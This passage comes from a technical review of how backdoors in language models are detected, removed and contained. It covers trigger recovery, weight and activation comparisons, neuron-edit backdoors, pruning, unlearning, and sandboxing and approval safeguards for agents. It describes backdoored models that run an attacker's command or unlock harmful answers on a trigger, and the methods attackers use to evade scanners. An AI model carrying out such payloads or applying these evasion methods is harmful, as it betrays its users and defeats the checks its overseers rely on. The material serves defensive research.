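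This suggests a serious weakness in Microsoft's method, but the test covered only the step that draws out memorised text. It used one sampling setting and samples of 30 tokens, whereas Microsoft's scanner uses 510 combinations. Triggered examples made up only about 5% of the model's fine-tuning data, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. This smaller share might explain the result just as well as the kind of trigger does.

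In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover semantic triggers by starting with a known payload. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt mentioned fruit, fruit together with snow sports, or astrology in prophetic language. Their simplest method calculates which change in the model's activations would make the reply more likely, then finds the features of a sparse autoencoder that best match that change.

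This method and a more elaborate one recovered all three triggers. For the astrology model, one researcher planted the backdoor and another, who knew only the reply, found the trigger. However, the replies often contained clues to the trigger's subject, and a fixed reply may be easier to trace than a varied one.

The methods failed in more realistic tests. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the model's warnings about bananas. They found changes in activation that produced the warning but had no recognisable connection with peanuts. The peanut test most resembles planted web text, because the model learned the rule from documents rather than example conversations. They also tried to recover "Mars" from the names of its two moons in an unmodified model, with little success.

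### Comparing activations with a clean model

The alternative that Haselhorst and colleagues propose needs neither a known payload nor memorised poison. They take a public model assumed to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. This copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but sees few or no examples of the backdoor, so the two models should differ most on prompts near the trigger. For each prompt x, they add up the differences in direction over all layers:

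$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \cos\left(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)$$

Here h_l is the residual stream at the prompt's last token in layer l.

They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, covering ordinary subjects and a few close to the triggers. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts activated the backdoor. For all eight backdoored models tested, groups related to the trigger ranked higher than they would by chance. The ranking gives a tester a list of suspicious subjects to explore with more specific prompts.

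The method is less useful when the trigger is a rare string, which has no neighbouring subjects. Two of the models answered harmful requests after a secret string. The ranking couldn't reveal the string, but requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks stood out, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. This isn't conclusive, because two clean models can also differ in how they refuse.

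The choice of reference model also affects the strength of the signal. Trigger prompts for two Qwen backdoors scored about 7 to 10 standard deviations above normal with a Qwen reference, but only about 3 to 4 with a Llama reference. A developer whose whole model family trained on the same poisoned pages might therefore have to use a reference from another family and accept a weaker signal.

To evade detection, an attacker who knows the method can penalise differences from a clean model during training. This made the Harry Potter model's backdoor hard to learn, which Haselhorst and colleagues take as a sign that it can't easily evade detection. But with one mild penalty, the revealing group fell from first place to 31st and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which might be enough for an attacker who needs only one success. This evasion requires control of the training objective, which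 a web attacker doesn't have.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* recovers triggers without running the suspect at all. The tester needs the base model from which the suspect was fine-tuned and several clean fine-tuned versions of that base. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to respond to a particular token, the change in its weights should have an unusually strong effect on that token. The method measures this for each token k as

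$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert$$

where ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and a trusted reference's, and x_k is the token's usual input to the layer. It averages this over several weight matrices.

The raw measurement mostly reflects the base model. Two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78 in which tokens appeared important. The method therefore compares each token's value with its mean μ and standard deviation s among clean models:

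$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

It takes each token's highest z in the early layers and returns the top-ranked word or word fragment. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, this was part of the trigger. Attackers who took countermeasures sometimes defeated it:

| What the attacker did | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing to avoid detection | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
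| Left them unchanged at first, then trained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Trained only later layers and filled the first 13 with innocent-looking changes | 0 of 16 |
| Added the detection formula to the training objective as a penalty | 0 of 2 at every penalty strength |

With the penalty, the backdoor still worked every time and the model answered ordinary questions as accurately as before. The trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the weights of every penalised model, but it no longer ranked first overall. Reporting the top token from each place would have found it, but would also have produced more candidates to check and an unknown number of false alarms.

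These tests covered models with at most 0.5 billion parameters, one simple task, and a trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. The paper also cites a different weight-based detector that separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only slightly better than chance at 7 billion. Web poisoning presents a more basic obstacle, because if the backdoor entered during pretraining, the base model has it too, and subtracting the base model from the suspect model removes the evidence.

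### A backdoor in seven neurons

An attacker with access to a model's weights can plant a backdoor without training the model. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, call their method for this Lazarus. It edits dormant neurons, units in the model's last MLP that contribute almost nothing on ordinary inputs. A neuron n adds to the residual stream the vector

$$a_n(h)\, w_n, \qquad a_n(h) = \text{silu}(g_n \cdot h)\,(u_n \cdot h)$$

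where h is the input to the layer, g_n and u_n determine when the neuron is active, and w_n determines which tokens it makes more likely. The function silu(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to zero when z is strongly negative. An edited neuron stays nearly silent until the trigger is present, then promotes one token of the payload. Several of them act in turn to produce a short command.

In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for terminal work, seven edited neurons out of more than 12,000 produced the payload in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the ordinary ones. The researchers needed only 23 example sessions to fit them. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, six neurons succeeded 51.0% of the time when fitted on 23 sessions and 83.7% when fitted on 2,393. Claude Code discovered the central idea on its own in February 2026.

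AI agents also built a detector for these edits. Without a clean reference model, it flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of unedited ones. If one model in 1,000 had such an edit, fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have one, so this detector can only select models for closer inspection.

Comparing a model with its original weights is much more reliable, because Lazarus changes a few weights by a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many slightly. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He recommends knowing where a model came from and checking that nobody changed it between its developer and its deployment. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

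Finding such an edit is different from finding a backdoor learned from web text. Training can spread a learned backdoor over many parts of a model, as it did in Gaperon-8B, so a detector that looks for a few abnormal neurons could easily miss it. Comparing the model with the developer's original weights wouldn't help either, because those weights would already contain the backdoor.

### Backdoors that no efficient scan can find

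Some backdoors are undetectable for mathematical reasons. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant backdoors in certain simple neural networks that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. In cryptography, this means that for every efficient test T,

$$\left|\, P(T \text{ flags a backdoored model}) - P(T \text{ flags a clean model}) \,\right| \leq \varepsilon$$

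where ε shrinks extremely fast as the network's security setting increases. A test could flag every backdoored model only by also flagging practically every clean one. Finding the trigger would be impossible too, because a tester who found it could use it to expose the backdoor.

The proof covers two kinds of two-layer network with random features, which are far simpler than language models. It also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems of finding a hidden pattern in noisy data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites later work that extends undetectable backdoors to pretrained image models, and other work on a class of deep networks where even unlimited computing power wouldn't help a tester detect the backdoor.

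All of these results assume an attacker who constructs the weights, such as a company that trains a model for a customer. Someone who publishes web pages has to rely on ordinary training to teach the model the backdoor. The paper cites an argument by Kaneko that this limits what such an attacker can hide. A backdoor is undetectable in this way only if the rule that recognises its trigger is too hard to learn. But poisoning works only if training can learn the rule from examples, and Kaneko argues that a tester with the weights could then reconstruct it. A scanner that finds web-planted backdoors may therefore be possible, but the argument doesn't provide one, and existing methods have mostly been tested on easier targets.

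## Remove a backdoor, or limit what it can do

If a scan recovers a backdoor's trigger, the developer can put the trigger into new training data and teach the model to ignore it. A developer who only suspects there is a backdoor has to weaken the parts of the model that a backdoor is likely to use, and can't directly check whether this worked.

### When the trigger is known

Developers who know a backdoor's trigger can insert it into ordinary text, keep the normal continuation, and retrain the model on the result, so that it learns to continue as if the trigger weren't there. *Simulate and Eliminate* calls a version of this method "overwrite supervised fine-tuning".

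Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested backdoor removal on six pretrained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each model had eight backdoors, each triggered by its own set of three odd words. The backdoors made the model switch to French or German, adopt a positive or negative tone, write in upper or lower case, or output one of two fixed sentences. To remove one backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into 1% of a sample of web documents and trained the model on the sample for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens. This was more than enough to suppress the trigger, while the same training without the trigger left the backdoors intact. Scores on three standard benchmarks were mostly within a point of those after training without the trigger.

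A scanner may recover only an approximation of the trigger. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to approximate the trigger from a poisoned dataset. They then retrained the backdoored model, an older text classifier called BERT, on correctly labeled examples containing the approximate trigger. Average attack success fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. In the worst case, where the trigger was a sentence structure, accuracy dropped from 91% to 70%. Someone who downloads a model usually can't use this method, because it needs the poisoned data.

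Testing only the exact trigger after retraining isn't enough, since parts of it may still work. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to comply with harmful requests that contained the words "Current year: 2024". The model complied with 66% of test requests that contained the full phrase and 54% of those that contained only "2024". The data used to plant the backdoor had no harmful requests without the trigger, so some of this compliance may come from the model refusing less in general.

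A tester should try fragments, misspellings and different word orders of the trigger, and put each one in user messages, files and tool results. If the trigger is an ordinary string, the model must also still handle it properly. For example, after a file-path backdoor is removed, an agent should still be able to install software in the folder that triggered it, without adding the attacker's command.

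Ability tests should include written answers as well as multiple-choice questions. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to what a model writes. The paper tested activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's activations while it runs. In 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, a direction built from generic questions worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but building it requires knowing the trigger.

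### Training against changed activations

A trigger works by changing the model's activations, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger can search for harmful changes directly. Latent adversarial training does this in two alternating steps. The first finds a small change to the activations that makes the model behave as badly as possible, and the second trains the model to behave well despite that change:

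$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x, y, \delta) \right]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is a prompt, and y is a good answer. The loss L is high when the model gives y a low probability, δ is the change to the activations, and ε limits its size. The training weakens a backdoor if the changes it finds resemble the one the trigger causes. An attacker would want a backdoor whose effect lies outside the range the training searches, and a rare payload, such as one particular command, may lie outside it even if the attacker didn't plan for that.

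CROW, a related method, slightly perturbs the model's input and trains the model so that its activations change smoothly from layer to layer. When Li, Han and colleagues tested it on five models with backdoors that unlock harmful answers, the average attack success rate fell only from 65.2% to 44.6%.

### Purification without a clean reference

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, reports on three ways to disable backdoors (Antipov, 2026). The one meant for unknown backdoors comes from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026).

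Their method relies on the idea that different backdoors use some of the same parts of a model. The defender makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. In each pair, one copy learns a new backdoor mixed with clean examples, and the other learns only the clean examples. Subtracting the second copy's parameters from the first's gives Δ, the change due to the new backdoor. Anything already in the suspect, including the attacker's backdoor, is in both copies and mostly cancels out. The method then scores each channel j, a small group of parameters in an MLP:

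$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \lVert \Delta_{i,j} \rVert \; + \; \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<k} \max\{0,\, \cos(\Delta_{i,j}, \Delta_{k,j})\}$$

The first term is large if the N new backdoors changed the channel a lot, and the second is large if they changed it in similar directions. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model, then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples to restore its fluency.

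The table shows attack success for Llama 2 chat models, averaged over five kinds of attack. One payload made the model answer with a chosen sentiment, and the other made it refuse ordinary requests. The last two columns are for a defender who can change the whole model and one who can change only a LoRA adapter.

| Model and payload | Before | 200 clean examples only | CROW | Purified, whole model | Purified, adapter |
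|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment | 28.2% | 29.2% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 7B, refusal | 82.0% | 82.7% | 51.4% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| 13B, sentiment | 52.4% | 52.2% | 24.5% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 13B, refusal | 87.7% | 87.8% | 68.4% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

Antipov writes that attack success fell from almost 100% to between 0 and 10% in some tests, all of which used the other two methods. One removes suspicious directions from a fine-tuned adapter. The other adds a separate block to the model before training, steers the backdoor into it, and switches the block off before use.

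Even a small remaining success rate matters when an attacker gets many tries. A 2.1% success rate per answer could mean up to a 49% chance of at least one success in 32 answers (Pass@32), though the chance would be lower if the payloads were concentrated in a few prompts.

Li and Kim found that purification restored part of the ability that a 7B model with one of the sentiment backdoors had lost. The model's average on eight standard tests rose from 62.8% to 63.5%, compared with 66.3% for the original clean model. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 13.6% to 17.6%, compared with 23.0% for the clean model, and its rating for conversation rose from 3.52 to 5.68 out of 10, compared with 6.27. Changing only the adapter raised the test scores further, to 66.5% on the standard tests and 20.9% on the mathematics problems, but gave a slightly lower conversation rating of 5.56.

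All five attacks existed before this method, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who planned for it. Such an attacker could try to store the backdoor in channels that the defender's practice backdoors barely change. An attacker who plants text on the web has little control over where a model stores the backdoor, but a backdoor learned over a whole pretraining run might still be stored differently from one added in a short fine-tuning run.

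A developer who acts on suspicion alone may also treat a clean model. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested a method that removes the strongest direction from an adapter. When applied to a harmless adapter that gave short answers, the method removed what the adapter had learned, and the average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters. The paper recommends screening models first and treating only those whose behaviour looks suspicious. *Plato's Form* (2026) reports that its own method, which learns what backdoors look like from pairs of clean and backdoored models, does little harm to clean ones.

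### Pruning suspect neurons

Pruning removes neurons or reduces their influence. Li, Han and colleagues first search for a string of three tokens that makes the model treat harmful requests like ordinary ones. They then compare each neuron's average activity on harmful requests with the string, A_trig, and on requests without it, A_normal. When both are positive, they select neurons that satisfy

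$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}} > \eta \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}} > \lambda$$

where η and λ are thresholds. In some parts of the MLP they also select neurons whose activity changes sign. They then scale down the weights of the selected neurons, about 0.1% of the total.

The tests used 712 harmful requests and four kinds of attack, with triggers such as "BadMagic" and "Discussing OpenAI". The table gives average attack success.

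| Model | Before | Safety fine-tuning | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | under 0.1% |

Pruning also reduced attack success from 56.5% to 7.3% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The models kept about 97% of their scores on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. But simple safety fine-tuning worked nearly as well or better on Gemma and the two Qwen models, so pruning has a clear advantage only on the Llama models.

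A real defender would have trouble reproducing these results. The search accepted a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the true trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate that threshold. The search also looked only for strings that unlock harmful answers, so it wouldn't find a backdoor that runs a command or writes insecure code. None of the four attacks was designed to resist pruning. An attacker who controls training could try to spread the backdoor over many neurons so that no single neuron passes the thresholds.

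The evidence on how widely backdoors spread within a model is mixed. In Llama-2-7B, Li and Kim had to undo the poisoned changes in at least 12 consecutive MLPs to disable a backdoor, and any few that remained could still activate it. It is therefore surprising that pruning 0.1% of neurons is enough to remove a backdoor, possibly because the pruned backdoors all suppressed refusals, and refusing may depend on fewer neurons than the payloads Li and Kim studied.

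### Planting known backdoors and unlearning them

Bouger and colleagues found that teaching a model to ignore one trigger can weaken backdoors with other triggers. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed letter case also suppressed the French one. They suggest that a defender could weaken any unknown backdoors by planting others and then removing them.

The most relevant results come from Gaperon-8B, whose French and German triggers date from its pretraining. Removing either of these backdoors also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had planted later, weakened both. A defender can therefore sometimes weaken a backdoor that came from pretraining data by planting a new one in the finished model and then removing it.

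The two fixed sentences were the exception. In Llama-3.1-8B, they still worked almost every time after other kinds of backdoor were removed. The terminal command that Hu and colleagues planted may also survive this kind of removal, since it too is a fixed string.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activity of every attention head and MLP on prompts with a given trigger. The distance between removals i and j is

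$$D_{ij} = \sum_l \left| \bar{d}_i^{(l)} - \bar{d}_j^{(l)} \right|$$

where d̄ is the average change in component l. Removing backdoor i usually suppressed backdoor j only if this distance was small. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B. The measure can't tell a defender whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger.

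Each main trigger was three odd words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. When Bouger and colleagues changed the trigger for a positive tone to ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, although removing the owl backdoor weakened the French one. They also warn that attackers could design backdoors whose removal requires unusual changes.

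The planting stage itself lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Qwen3-8B fell from 74.7% to 70.0% and stayed there through backdoor removal, while Llama-3.1-8B lost only about a point. The researchers attribute these losses to the extra training on web text, not to the backdoors.

*Backdoor Collapse* similarly plants known backdoors and then fine-tunes the model to answer normally. It reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% afterwards across several models. One kind of backdoor could still survive despite that low average, as the fixed sentences did.

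### Why a failed trigger doesn't prove removal

A trigger can stop working while the model still associates it with the payload. In the *Sleeper Agents* replication, payloads that had disappeared came back during further clean training. The trigger may also produce a payload the tester isn't looking for, or the model may have a second backdoor.

Other strings may have the same effect as the original trigger. Li, Han and colleagues found strings that worked about as often as the real triggers, though they had almost nothing in common with them and most were gibberish. These strings may not depend on the backdoor, because the researchers' search resembles a known way of making ordinary models ignore their safety training. Running the same search on an unpoisoned copy of the model would help show whether they do.

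In the most convincing test of a removal method, one team would plant backdoors and another would try to remove them without knowing the triggers or payloads. To test the method against backdoors from web text, the first team should plant them in pretraining data, with ordinary strings and topics among the triggers and a fixed command among the payloads. That team should also know the removal method in advance, so that it can try to design backdoors that survive it.

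After the repair, the first team would test each trigger and its variants, sampling many answers per prompt, and compare the answers with those of an unpoisoned model given the same treatment. They would then fine-tune the repaired model on ordinary data and test it again, in case a payload returned. A good result would show that the method works on backdoors like the planted ones, but it would not rule out a backdoor in a particular suspect model, which might contain a different kind.

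### Repair, return to a checkpoint, or retrain

Repair takes far less compute than pretraining. The removal run of Bouger and colleagues used 84 million tokens, about one seventy-thousandth of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion. Planting backdoors first would bring the total to about 294 million, or one twenty-thousandth. Compute for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so it should differ by similar factors. But a developer who repairs a pretrained model has to repeat its post-training, which took 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3 and would use far more compute than the repair.

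Returning to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from during training) works well if the poison entered late. If the poison was in the fine-tuning data, the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat less than 1% of the training.

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint works badly if the poison was scattered through pretraining. With 250 poisoned documents at random positions, the first would appear on average 1/251, or 0.4%, of the way through, so a checkpoint from before any of them would be almost useless. A developer might accept a checkpoint trained on 100 of them, since 100 were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. It would come about 40% of the way through, leaving 60% of pretraining to repeat. Another payload might need fewer than 100 documents, so this checkpoint could still have a backdoor.

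Pretraining again from the start is the most expensive remedy, and it removes only the effects of poisoned documents that the developer has deleted from the data. It is the most reliable option if the developer knows the payload and can trace the documents that produced it. A developer who only suspects a backdoor may miss those documents, then pay for a second pretraining run and get the same backdoor.

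People who adopt someone else's model can't pretrain it again, but they may be able to combine it with another model. *Lethe* (2025) trains a clean model on a small dataset and merges it into the suspect model to dilute the backdoor. *Cut the Deadwood Out*, by Tong, Li and colleagues, replaces suspect parts of a model with the matching parts of a second model, without retraining. If both models learned from the same poisoned web pages, the replacement parts might contain the backdoor too. Switching to an unrelated model may be simpler.

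### Safeguards for a model that can't be cleared

Hu and colleagues consider monitoring an agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean training data. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command before it can do damage, and software outside the model can block it. The same safeguards also limit the harm from prompt injections and ordinary mistakes.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that fixes a website's layout doesn't need the customer database or the password for the live site, and without access to them it can't leak them. Isolated execution runs the agent's commands in a container or virtual machine, separate from the user's own files. If that environment can reach only a short list of approved addresses, a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server fails.

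Approval means a person or a separate program must accept risky commands before they run. The harness should show the exact command, because the model's description may leave out the harmful part. People stop reading carefully when they have to approve everything, so it helps to require approval only for commands that install software, delete files, use passwords or contact a new address.

What happens after a reviewer catches a bad command matters as much as how often they catch one. Suppose an agent produces the payload on 50.9% of triggered requests, as the 4B model of Hu and colleagues did with the file path, and a reviewer catches 95% of the payloads. If the reviewer simply rejects each one and carries on, the chance that at least one gets through in 30 triggered requests is

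$$1 - (1 - 0.509 \times 0.05)^{30} \approx 54\%$$

If they stop using the model after the first catch, the attack has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, because the reviewer would have to miss the first payload.

| Payload | What can stop or limit it | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Download and run a script | Restricted network access, approval | A script on an approved site |
| Delete files | Working on a copy, backups | Changes to the copy that the user later accepts |
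| Send out private data | No access to secrets, restricted network access | Data hidden in a request to an approved service |
| Write obviously insecure code | Code scanning, review, security tests | Flaws that no rule or test covers |
| Write subtly insecure code | Expert review, a design with safe defaults | Anything the reviewers miss |
| Give false answers | Checking against other sources | Claims that nobody checks |

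Isolating an agent and requiring approval for its actions do little against insecure code, because the agent doesn't need to run anything harmful. It writes a file, the user accepts it, and the flaw leaves the isolated environment with the rest of the program. Ordinary tests don't help much either, because they check how the program handles normal input, and vulnerable code usually handles it correctly. A test for cross-site scripting, for example, has to submit a script as input and check that the page displays it as plain text.

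Static analysis and review by a second model can catch more, though some flaws are disguised to get past both. The second model should come from a different developer, which makes it less likely to have the same backdoor. For code that handles passwords, payments or text from strangers, a person with security experience should read every change. Having the model call a tested library for these jobs is safer than having it write its own version.

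A team should also record which model and prompt produced each piece of code. If a flaw turns up later, they can then find everything else that model wrote and check it for the same mistake.
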